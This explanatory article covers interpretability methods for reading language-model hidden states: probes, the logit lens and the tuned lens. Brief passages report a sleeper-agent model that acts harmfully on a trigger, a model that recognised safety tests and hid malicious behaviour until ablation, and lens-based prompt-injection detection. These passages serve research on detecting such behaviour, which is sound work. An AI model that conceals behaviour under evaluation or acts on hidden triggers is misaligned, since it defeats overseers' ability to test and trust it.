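# Using a language model's own components to read its hidden states

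## How a language model builds and reads its hidden states

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. To compute these probabilities, a transformer creates a long vector of numbers for each position in the text and revises it layer by layer. These vectors are the model's hidden states, also called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what they contain.

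One family of methods reads a model's hidden states using parts of the model itself. The part may be the output layer, the attention weights, the decoder or a second copy of the whole model. What the method reports about a hidden state is called the readout, and it may be a ranked list of words or a paragraph of prose. These methods need little computation or preparation, but each part was trained for a job other than reading hidden states, so a readout can reflect that training as much as the content of the state. Researchers call a readout faithful when its content comes from the state rather than from the part used to read it.

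### From a token to a prediction

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. The vector's length, d, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). In the prompt "The capital of France is", the last token is "is", and its vector at this stage holds little more than the token's identity and nothing about France.

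The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention step and once from a feed-forward step. The running sum at a token position is the residual stream, and its value after layer ℓ is the hidden state h_ℓ.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. A layer has many attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. At the position of "is", a head multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to make a query. It uses a second matrix to make a key for that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales the results, and uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that sum to one. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

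Queries and keys determine only how much weight the head gives each position. A third matrix makes a value vector from the state at each position, and the head averages these vectors using the weights. A fourth matrix converts the average into a vector of length d, which is added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves. If a head at "is" puts most of its weight on "France", it probably moves something about France to "is", but the weight alone does not show what.

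The feed-forward step, often called the MLP, processes each position separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write its output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron compares the state with a pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in this step, so a link from France to Paris plausibly enters the stream here.

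Before each attention and feed-forward step, the model also normalizes the step's input vector. Many current models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned factor. After the last layer, L, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, with "Paris" receiving the highest if the model predicts correctly.

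### The residual sum

Because the layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, the final state is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after any layer as the embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward steps have added so far. Subtract that expression for layer ℓ from the same expression for layer L, and what remains is

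h_L = h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + u_(ℓ+2) + … + u_L

where u_k stands for everything layer k adds. A state from the middle of the network is therefore literally one of the terms of the final state.

The same holds for the logits if we treat the scale of the final normalization as a constant. Multiplication by W_U is linear, so each term on the right then makes its own contribution to the score of "Paris". The scale actually depends on all of h_L, including later updates, but researchers usually fix it at its value for the input being studied.

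h_ℓ does not necessarily reach the output intact. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads read a piece of the stream and write its negative, which frees the space for other uses. The later updates also depend on h_ℓ, since layers ℓ+1 and onward take it as input. Much of a middle state's effect on the prediction may come indirectly, through these updates.

Some of the largest recent models no longer compute the hidden state as a plain sum, so the formula above does not hold for them as written. DeepSeek's 2026 model series splits the residual stream into several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Kimi K3, a 93-layer model that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists as the largest open-weight release of July 2026, uses attention residuals instead. The input to each of its layers is a weighted average of the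 embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, with learned rather than equal weights (*Depth Memory*, 2026). Peng, Rai and colleagues warn in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

### Probes and borrowed parts

The individual entries of a hidden state need not mean anything, so nobody can read the state by looking at them. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Reading a hidden state therefore requires a tool fitted to the directions that the particular model uses.

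Researchers traditionally read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained separately from the model. They run the model on many texts, save the hidden states, label each with the property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun or a statement is true, and train the classifier to predict the label from the state. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant. If the probe does well on texts that were not used to train it, the property is decodable from the state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists syntactic parse trees, world knowledge and truthfulness among the things probes have recovered.

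Probes have two well-known drawbacks. A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so someone has to think of that property and find labelled examples. It may also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may be detecting which word is present, since most words belong to only one category. Barez and colleagues describe a check, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, that compares the probe's performance on the real labels with its performance when trained on randomly assigned ones. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well, its success on the real ones mostly reflects its own capacity.

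Reading hidden states with a part of the model itself requires no labels. The unembedding matrix, W_U, already scores every token in the vocabulary, so it can reveal a concept that no one thought to look for. It also fits the length and format of the model's hidden states without extra training. A full copy of the model can produce sentences as well.

During training, the unembedding matrix W_U received only final hidden states, and it was adjusted only to score the next token. Training did not require the middle layers to produce states that W_U can decode. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, each layer may store a concept along whichever direction suits the next stage of the computation, and only the last layers have to align with W_U. The logit lens, which applies W_U to earlier states, assumes that the directions match in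 every layer.

Despite its name, the unembedding should not be the inverse of the embedding. Elhage and colleagues show why using a transformer with no layers. This model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Given "Barack", its output should favour "Obama", whereas a true inverse would return "Barack".

Reading hidden states with other components involves other assumptions. A head's attention weights determine how much each value vector counts in an average, but Ferrando and colleagues note that treating the weights as a measure of which words mattered ignores how large those vectors are. Methods that use a whole model involve the most assumptions. Patchscopes and SelfIE, for example, insert a hidden state into a model's prompt and ask the model to describe it. The model learned to continue ordinary text, and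 Barez and colleagues observe that an inserted state can push it into conditions unlike those of its training, which may make the description worse. The model also knows many facts from training, so it can produce a fluent answer even if the state doesn't contain the answer.

Probes also rest on assumptions. But whoever trains a probe chooses the training data and can train a second probe as a control, whereas a component taken from the language model has already been trained.

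### Three claims that a readout may support

Researchers use readouts to argue that information can be decoded from a hidden state, that the model uses it, or that it goes beyond what a reader could learn from the input text. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that information can be decoded from the hidden states. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for spatial and temporal information, which improved through the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. This shows that the information is present in an accessible form, which is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave well unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024, that makes it behave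 harmfully. The experimenters used pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant says yes or no to doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average state for "no" from the average for "yes". The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99 percent, where 50 is chance. Such a detector works even if the model itself doesn't use that direction.

Being decodable from a hidden state is a weak requirement if the decoder can be arbitrarily powerful. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard decoder-only transformers two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The proof treats a model as a smooth function of its weights and shows that random initialization followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing weights that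 cause a collision. The team found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at one layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until the states match. A powerful enough decoder could therefore in principle recover any fact about the prompt from the state, so it is more informative to ask how simple a decoder can be and still recover that fact.

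Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying that the information can be decoded. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer can be decoded from the logits but never affects the model's choice. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's logits for the two answers be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always lower, so the model always answers "0". Yet the second logit is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so anyone who inspects it can tell which answer was right.

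To show that a model uses information in its hidden state, researchers have to intervene on that state. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction from the state and observe the effect on the output. For a probe with direction w, they subtract from h its component along w, leaving h − (h·w / |w|²) w. In patching, they replace a state in one run with the state from another run and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, during safety tests, readouts of a model's hidden states contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the test. Removing the corresponding directions could bring out malicious behaviour that had stayed hidden, so something in those directions was evidently affecting what the model did.

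An ablation that has little effect is harder to interpret, because models hold the same information in more than one place. Peng and colleagues trained a model with four parallel residual streams, zeroed two of them, and then restored one. Restoring that stream undid 58 to 84 percent of the damage to the model's predictions, averaged over layers, depending on the pair. An experimenter who had removed only the other stream might have thought it unimportant.

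The remaining claim concerns privileged information, a term that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* for facts about the subject model, the one under study, that an observer can get from its internal states but not by prompting. They used questions from earlier evaluations of readers, which are models that turn inserted hidden states into text. A typical question asks for the currency of a country named in the prompt. A specially trained reader, working from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, answered 64 percent correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38 percent correctly. The same Llama model also scored 64 percent when given only the text of the prompt and the question. High accuracy on these questions therefore does not show that the reader learned anything from the hidden states beyond what was in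 the prompt.

A fairer test needs a fact that the subject model has learned and that neither the prompt nor the reader can supply. Li and colleagues invented a set of people, along with their names, countries, foods and games, and trained the subject model on their biographies. They confirmed that it had learned the facts, then gave its hidden states to readers that had never seen the biographies. Both reading methods scored zero on all six attributes.

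## The logit lens: applying the output layer early

The simplest way to read a hidden state with part of the model is to skip the remaining layers and pass the state straight to the output layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this technique in an August 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before. Several later methods began as attempts to fix the logit lens's flaws.

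### The procedure

To apply the lens at layer ℓ, a researcher runs the model on a text and saves the hidden state h_ℓ at one token position. The researcher then puts that state through the model's final normalization, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U and takes the softmax:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for every layer and position and print the top token for each in a grid. At the last layer, the formula is the same as the model's output computation, so the result must match the model's real prediction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks this for every prompt, which would expose errors such as normalizing twice. When a word spans several tokens, the study tracks only the first.

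nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes gave words of roughly the right kind. Guesses from the middle layers were often close to the final prediction, and the later layers refined them. After "an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" in some layers before it changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it gave "million" and later a comma, when the right answer was "billion".

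When a word ranks low in the lens's readout, it can be hard to tell why, as one prompt in the post shows. The text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and went on to "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. Attention may have copied it from the earlier sentence only at that point, or it may have arrived sooner in a form that W_U does not decode. The lens gives the same readout in both cases. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" partly to caution that the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

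### Later updates set to zero

The model's logits, written out with the residual sum, are W_U norm(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L). The logit lens sets every update after layer ℓ to zero, which leaves W_U norm(h_ℓ). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way. *What do your logits know?* calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits". People often describe the readout as what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ, which is a fair description of the arithmetic, although a model never stops there in ordinary training.

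Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, derive the lens from Taylor's theorem, which rebuilds a function near a chosen point from its value and derivatives at that point. A jet is the truncated Taylor formula treated as an operator on functions. Write Dec for the final normalization and unembedding together. Expanding Dec around h_ℓ and evaluating the result at h_L gives

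Dec(h_L) = Dec(h_ℓ) + D Dec(h_ℓ)(h_L − h_ℓ) + higher-order terms

where D Dec is the first derivative. The left side is the model's actual output. The first term on the right is the logit lens, which makes the lens a zeroth-order expansion, the crudest one possible. Everything after that term is the remainder that the lens leaves out. Taylor's theorem promises a small remainder only when h_L is close to h_ℓ, and nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Chen and colleagues themselves present their expansions as ways of rewriting a computation and warn that the remainder need not shrink as the order rises.

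A linear network shows what the remainder contains. Suppose a model has two layers that multiply their input by matrices A₁ and A₂, an embedding E and no normalization. Its output is

W_U (I + A₂)(I + A₁)E = W_U (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)E

which is a sum of four paths from input to output. Applied after the first layer, the lens gives W_U (I + A₁)E and so keeps two of them. The two missing paths add up to W_U A₂h₁, which is everything that the second layer makes out of h₁. A piece of information in h₁ could therefore decide the model's answer, by way of the second layer, and leave no trace in the readout.

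Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the first-order term. Across several GPT models and 100 example sentences, the resulting logits correlated better with the models' real logits than the plain lens's logits did, and on GPT-Neo 2.7B the top tokens made more sense. Part of the improvement is to be expected, because the first-order term contains h_L and so includes what the later layers added as well as what was in h_ℓ.

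### A concept stored in another direction

The lens can also go wrong when h_ℓ already contains the answer. For example, a toy model might have hidden states with two coordinates and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Mars" and "red", whose unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without normalization, a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the hidden state.

Suppose the middle layer stores the concept Mars along (0, 1), and the later layers rotate every state 90 degrees clockwise, which moves Mars to (1, 0) before the output layer. The lens computes a logit of 0 for "Mars" and 1 for "red" from the middle state. The softmax then gives "red" a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The model's final output instead gives "Mars" a probability of 0.73.

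| Concept in the middle layer | Middle state | Lens readout | Final state | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | (0, 1) | red, 0.73 | (1, 0) | Mars, 0.73 |
| red | (−1, 0) | red, 0.73 | (0, 1) | red, 0.73 |

The second row follows from the same quarter turn. The lens gives the right word here only by luck, because it gives "red" for both concepts. An early readout that matches the final answer on a few prompts is therefore poor evidence that W_U fits the early layer.

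A linear probe could tell the middle states in this example apart perfectly, so they are not missing any information. Applying a quarter turn before W_U would repair the lens, which is the idea behind the tuned lens. nostalgebraist raised the same possibility in 2020, noting that a model could perform exactly GPT-2's computation while rotating its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, and that the lens would then produce nonsense. How much real models do this would have to be measured.

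### The evidence of 2023

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and had tried running each state through the model's last layer before decoding it. This helped somewhat, but Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The lens failed in a more misleading way on two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token, the one the model had just read. For a prompt ending in "Barack", the lens would then return "Barack" where the user expected a guess at the next word. The lens can therefore give different kinds of information between models and between layers, with no sign of the change in the readout.

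Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens favors certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged its probabilities for each token over a large dataset and did the same with the model's final probabilities. The two averages would match if the lens had no systematic preference. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens's overall probability for a token is on average one sixteenth of the model's, using a geometric mean that weights tokens by how often the model predicts them. By comparison, the divergence between the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was only 0.0068 bits.

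This bias undermines a common reading of the grids, that successive layers show the model updating its beliefs as evidence comes in. The lens's probabilities move in a predictable direction, which a rational agent's beliefs should not do. Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who knew the bias could make money by betting against those probabilities.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the logit lens gives frequent tokens far less probability than the model eventually does. This bias against common words shrinks with depth. Most of the lens's top guesses in early layers come from outside the thousand most frequent tokens, and they suggest this is likely because these less frequent tokens make up nearly all of the vocabulary. So if a word such as "the" rises steadily through the layers of a logit-lens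 plot, some of the rise may come from the bias shrinking.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the failures to two properties of the hidden states. First, the average of the later updates may be far from zero. A model can come to depend on that average as a constant, and the lens removes it. Second, a model can represent the same feature differently in different layers, which they call representational drift. To look for drift in Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer, which records how strongly each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The matrices grew less alike as the distance between layers increased, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it.

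This measurement shows that the middle layers produce states with different statistics from the ones W_U received in training. It does not prove that real models behave like the Mars example, because a change in covariance could come from either stretching or rotation.

### Normalization and very large coordinates

Normalization divides a hidden state by its overall size, which removes one difference between layers. Multiplying a state by two therefore leaves the readout practically unchanged, and growth with depth alone does not make the lens less effective.

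A few coordinates that are much larger than the rest create trouble. Researchers call these rogue dimensions, and they tend to be unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance so much that Belrose and colleagues had to remove them to see the gradual drift.

In a made-up example, a state has 1,000 coordinates, each of size 1, so the root mean square is 1 and normalization changes nothing. If one coordinate grows to 100, the root mean square rises to about 3.3, and normalization shrinks every other coordinate to about 0.3. If those other coordinates had given "Paris" a lead of 3 over "London" in the lens's logits, that lead falls to about 0.9, and the odds fall from about 20:1 to about 2.5:1.

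After the division, the large coordinate still has a value of about 30. This greatly increases the logit of any token whose unembedding vector has a positive entry for that coordinate, whatever the prompt. The model's own output can avoid these effects if later layers cancel the coordinate, but the lens is applied before they do so. The learned factors in the final normalization may not help, because they were trained on final states, in which the coordinate may be small.

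Rogue dimensions can therefore make an informative hidden state look uninformative. Belrose and colleagues note that the lens's poor prediction scores on some layers may be partly an artifact of these dimensions.

### Why the late layers stay readable

*interpreting GPT* also gives the main argument for expecting the lens to work. Every layer computes x + f(x), so a layer that adds little leaves the state in the same coordinates. Changing coordinates would require larger additions, and training doesn't push the layers toward those unless they improve the predictions. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favors many small changes over one large one. One change of size 1 adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, whereas ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

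Belrose and colleagues found support for this picture. They replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, with a step that leaves the hidden state unchanged. Removing the first layer made the predictions much worse, but removing any other had an almost imperceptible effect. If nearby layers used very different coordinates, removing one between them should have made the predictions much worse. They also compared each layer's update with the direction that would lower the prediction loss. In every layer, 95 percent or more of the updates pointed at least slightly in that direction. The alignment was weak in absolute terms but far stronger than chance.

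This evidence concerns neighboring layers, and small differences between them add up. Suppose the quarter turn in the Mars example were spread over 30 layers, at three degrees per layer. No single layer would change the state much, but the lens would give "red" after each of the first 14 layers, a tie after the 15th and "Mars" from the 16th on. Five layers from the end, with 15 degrees still to go, it would give "Mars" a probability of 0.67, close to the final 0.73. Such gradual drift would explain why the lens can be nearly useless early in a network and quite good near the end.

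The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the lens is highly informative for the last third of a network and often yields gibberish in the early layers. An early state may, for instance, hold information about word positions along directions at right angles to the unembedding vectors, where it does not affect any token's score.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the logit lens's accuracy on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The lens's top token was correct 3.0 percent of the time after the first layer, 8.6 percent after the sixth, 22.7 percent after the ninth and 34.4 percent after the eleventh. The model's own accuracy, after the twelfth layer, was 39.0 percent. A trained correction raised the lens's accuracy in the middle layers by several points but made little difference near the end.

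The lens's low accuracy in early layers is partly due to the model, which may have computed little of its prediction a quarter of the way through its processing. In the same study, "Lincoln" was already the top token after the first layer when the text read "Abraham", while "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, became the top token only in the last layer. The model may have computed "second" late, or it may have computed it earlier and translated it into output coordinates late. The lens alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

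### Narrower claims in recent studies

Careful users now draw stronger conclusions from a clear logit lens readout than from an unclear one. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, a study of GPT-2, Kongmanee (2025) argues that a good lens result is more informative than a good probe result. A probe can find the answer along any direction, whereas the lens finds it only along the direction that the output layer uses. However, a poor lens result does not mean that the answer is missing from the layer.

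Even a clear readout is little evidence of what causes the model's output. Barez and colleagues describe the lens as correlational, and *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* used the logit lens to track the probability of a forbidden word through a 28-layer model. The probability stayed near zero on every prompt for the first 22 layers. In the last six, it diverged between prompts on which the model went on to break the instruction and those on which it obeyed. Without the instruction, the probability rose almost identically in both groups, so the paper locates the instruction's effect in those six layers and then examines which components carry it. The evidence for a late divergence in the output direction is good. The paper also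 infers from the flat curves that the word was "not yet activated" in the earlier layers. That claim is stronger than the lens can support, because a word stored in other coordinates would produce the same flat curve.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) combined the lens with two other methods to study why models miscount letters. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models' accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers, but in most layers, linear probes recovered the right count from the state at the word's last token more than 80 percent of the time. The probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information did not reach that position.

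The team then applied the lens to prompts that the models got wrong and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers (wrong minus right). In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the increase in this gap came in the last two layers. The feed-forward step of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer added 9, and the last layer's feed-forward step added 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the increase came from the last feed-forward step, which added about 7.5 points.

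Since the team selected prompts with wrong answers, the gap was bound to be positive by the end, but the lens shows where it widens. The widening may also reflect a growing bias toward a default answer, which for Qwen was nearly always "1", more than the removal of a correct count. Datta and colleagues therefore checked the location by patching states from one prompt into a run on an altered prompt with a different count and measuring how far this restored the original answer. One attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently made the result worse, by 10 to 15 percent, which agrees with the lens result for that layer's attention. They describe patching as less precise than the lens for isolating suppression, so the agreement supports the lens result but doesn't prove it.

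A less demanding check is to repeat the analysis with a different lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can stand in for closed ones in explanations, reran its layer-by-layer analysis on 100 new prompts with a trained correction and found no significant change in the results. The paper describes this rerun as exploratory, and it used a single random seed and only some of the layers.

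## The tuned lens: fitting a correction for each layer

The logit lens replaces the later layers' updates with zero, and it treats every layer as if it stored concepts along the directions that the output layer uses. Belrose and colleagues tried to fix both problems with the tuned lens, which fits a small correction for each layer and applies it to the hidden state before decoding.

### The correction

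The tuned lens adds a learned constant b_ℓ to the state in place of the missing updates. It also multiplies the state by a learned d × d matrix A_ℓ, which converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the final layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) the translator for layer ℓ.

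In the Mars example, the right translator is a quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (y, −x) and adds no constant. With this translator, the lens gives the right word for both concepts.

The translator keeps the model's unembedding matrix. Training a new unembedding for each layer would mean fitting a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and there can be from about 50,000 to more than 250,000 of them. When Belrose and colleagues tried this, training took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions.

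### Training against the model's own output

Training adjusts the translator until the lens's distribution q is as close as possible to the model's final distribution p. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence grows when the lens assigns little probability to tokens that are likely under the model. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats.

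The translator is trained to match the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not push the translator to learn facts the model had not learned, a risk when a probe is trained on true labels.

Each translator starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, writes the corrected state as h + Wh + b, with W starting at zero. Weight decay then pulls the translator back toward the logit lens unless a correction improves the predictions. The original recipe used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

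### Results on prediction

Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a predictor gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity at every layer, and its results varied less from model to model. It also produced sensible predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, with far less bias toward particular tokens than the logit lens.

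In Pythia 12B, translators also worked on nearby layers they had not been trained on, with only a modest increase in prediction loss. The increase was larger when the two layers' hidden states had less similar covariance (the rank correlation between increase and similarity was −0.78). This is consistent with coordinates that drift gradually with depth.

Translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as translators trained on Vicuna directly. The copied translators increased the divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text, with no significant difference on conversations.

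The team also used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. They recorded the lens's log probabilities for the possible answers at every layer of Pythia 12B and trained outlier detectors on ordinary prompts. The detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual a single middle-layer state was, did equally well on those five, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task.

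### Does the model use the same directions?

A lens can predict well from features that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed each direction by replacing the state's component along it with that component's average over a dataset, because setting the component to zero might also remove a constant that the model relies on.

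They then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model's output.

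A second test measured whether the lens's output and the model's change in the same way when the hidden state is changed. The team took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the hidden state's components along these directions with the components from another text. The lens's probabilities and the model's moved in more similar directions at later layers. At every layer, the tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat more than the logit lens did.

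This is good evidence that the tuned lens decodes information that affects the model's output, but it does not show that the model has already reached the lens's answer at the layer being read.

### What the objective rewards

The training loss depends only on how well the lens predicts the final output. A lens can lower that loss without reading anything from the hidden state. For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its final probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) in half of all contexts and (0.5, 0.5) in the other half. A lens that always gives the average, (0.7, 0.3), does much better than a uniform guess:

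| Lens readout | KL when the model gives (0.9, 0.1) | KL when the model gives (0.5, 0.5) | Average KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0.368 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Always (0.7, 0.3) | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| The model's own distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two-token model of the Mars example, setting A_ℓ to zero and b_ℓ to (ln 0.7, ln 0.3) would produce the constant answer. This removes about 45 percent of the loss from a uniform guess. The lens can remove the remaining 0.102 nats only by using the state to distinguish the contexts.

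The constant answer also has no bias by the 2023 measure, because its average probabilities exactly match the model's. Low bias is therefore not evidence that a lens is reading the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that in the early layers of a large model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from b_ℓ. It also found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps.

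The objective encourages such skipping. Suppose the prompt is a question about the color of the fourth planet, and the middle state represents Mars but not yet its color. If such states usually lead to the answer "red", the translator can lower its loss by mapping the Mars direction to "red". The lens then outputs "red" before the model has looked up the color. The causal test would not detect this, because removing the Mars direction changes both the lens's output and the model's.

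Still, the lens's prediction at an early layer can be more accurate than the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers, following an earlier experiment by Halawi and colleagues. On a task about how pairs of sentences relate, the lens's accuracy peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, while the models' final answers were no better than chance. Although the lens was trained on ordinary text, it recovered information here that the later layers did not use.

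The tuned lens is therefore useful for measuring how early the output can be predicted, but poorly suited to determining what the model is computing at a given layer. Barez and colleagues also point out this limitation.

The tuned lens can show that the output is predictable by a certain layer, but not that it was unpredictable before then. Its readout is at most the best prediction an affine map can make from the hidden state, although the documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* library describes it as the best prediction available from that state. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduced a lens that keeps the model's later feed-forward steps and blocks any new information from earlier tokens. On GPT-2 XL, this lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens's loss did not get that low even at the last layer.

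### Studies of when the answer becomes predictable

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to study how predictions change across the layers of four models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They concluded that early layers produce statistical guesses, which later layers refine. But a lens would also predict common tokens if the hidden state gave it little information about the next token, so these guesses may come from the lens rather than the model.

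Gupta and colleagues responded to this objection by showing that the lens's average probabilities match the model's, but a constant answer would pass that check too. They also argued that a flaw in the lens would favor common words at every layer, whereas the pattern appears only in early ones. But such a flaw needn't affect every layer equally, because a constant answer is most useful where the hidden state gives the lens the least information.

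Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They reduced the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000, and it remained the second most common top token in the early layers. This makes it unlikely that the word appears so often merely because it dominated the training loss. A more direct test would feed the lens hidden states from unrelated texts and check whether its readout changes.

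Other results from the same study are harder to attribute to a constant. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token reached the top of the lens's ranking at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Names are too rare for a fixed list of common words to produce this pattern. The pattern supports the claim that once the model has the first token of a name, the later tokens are predictable at earlier layers.

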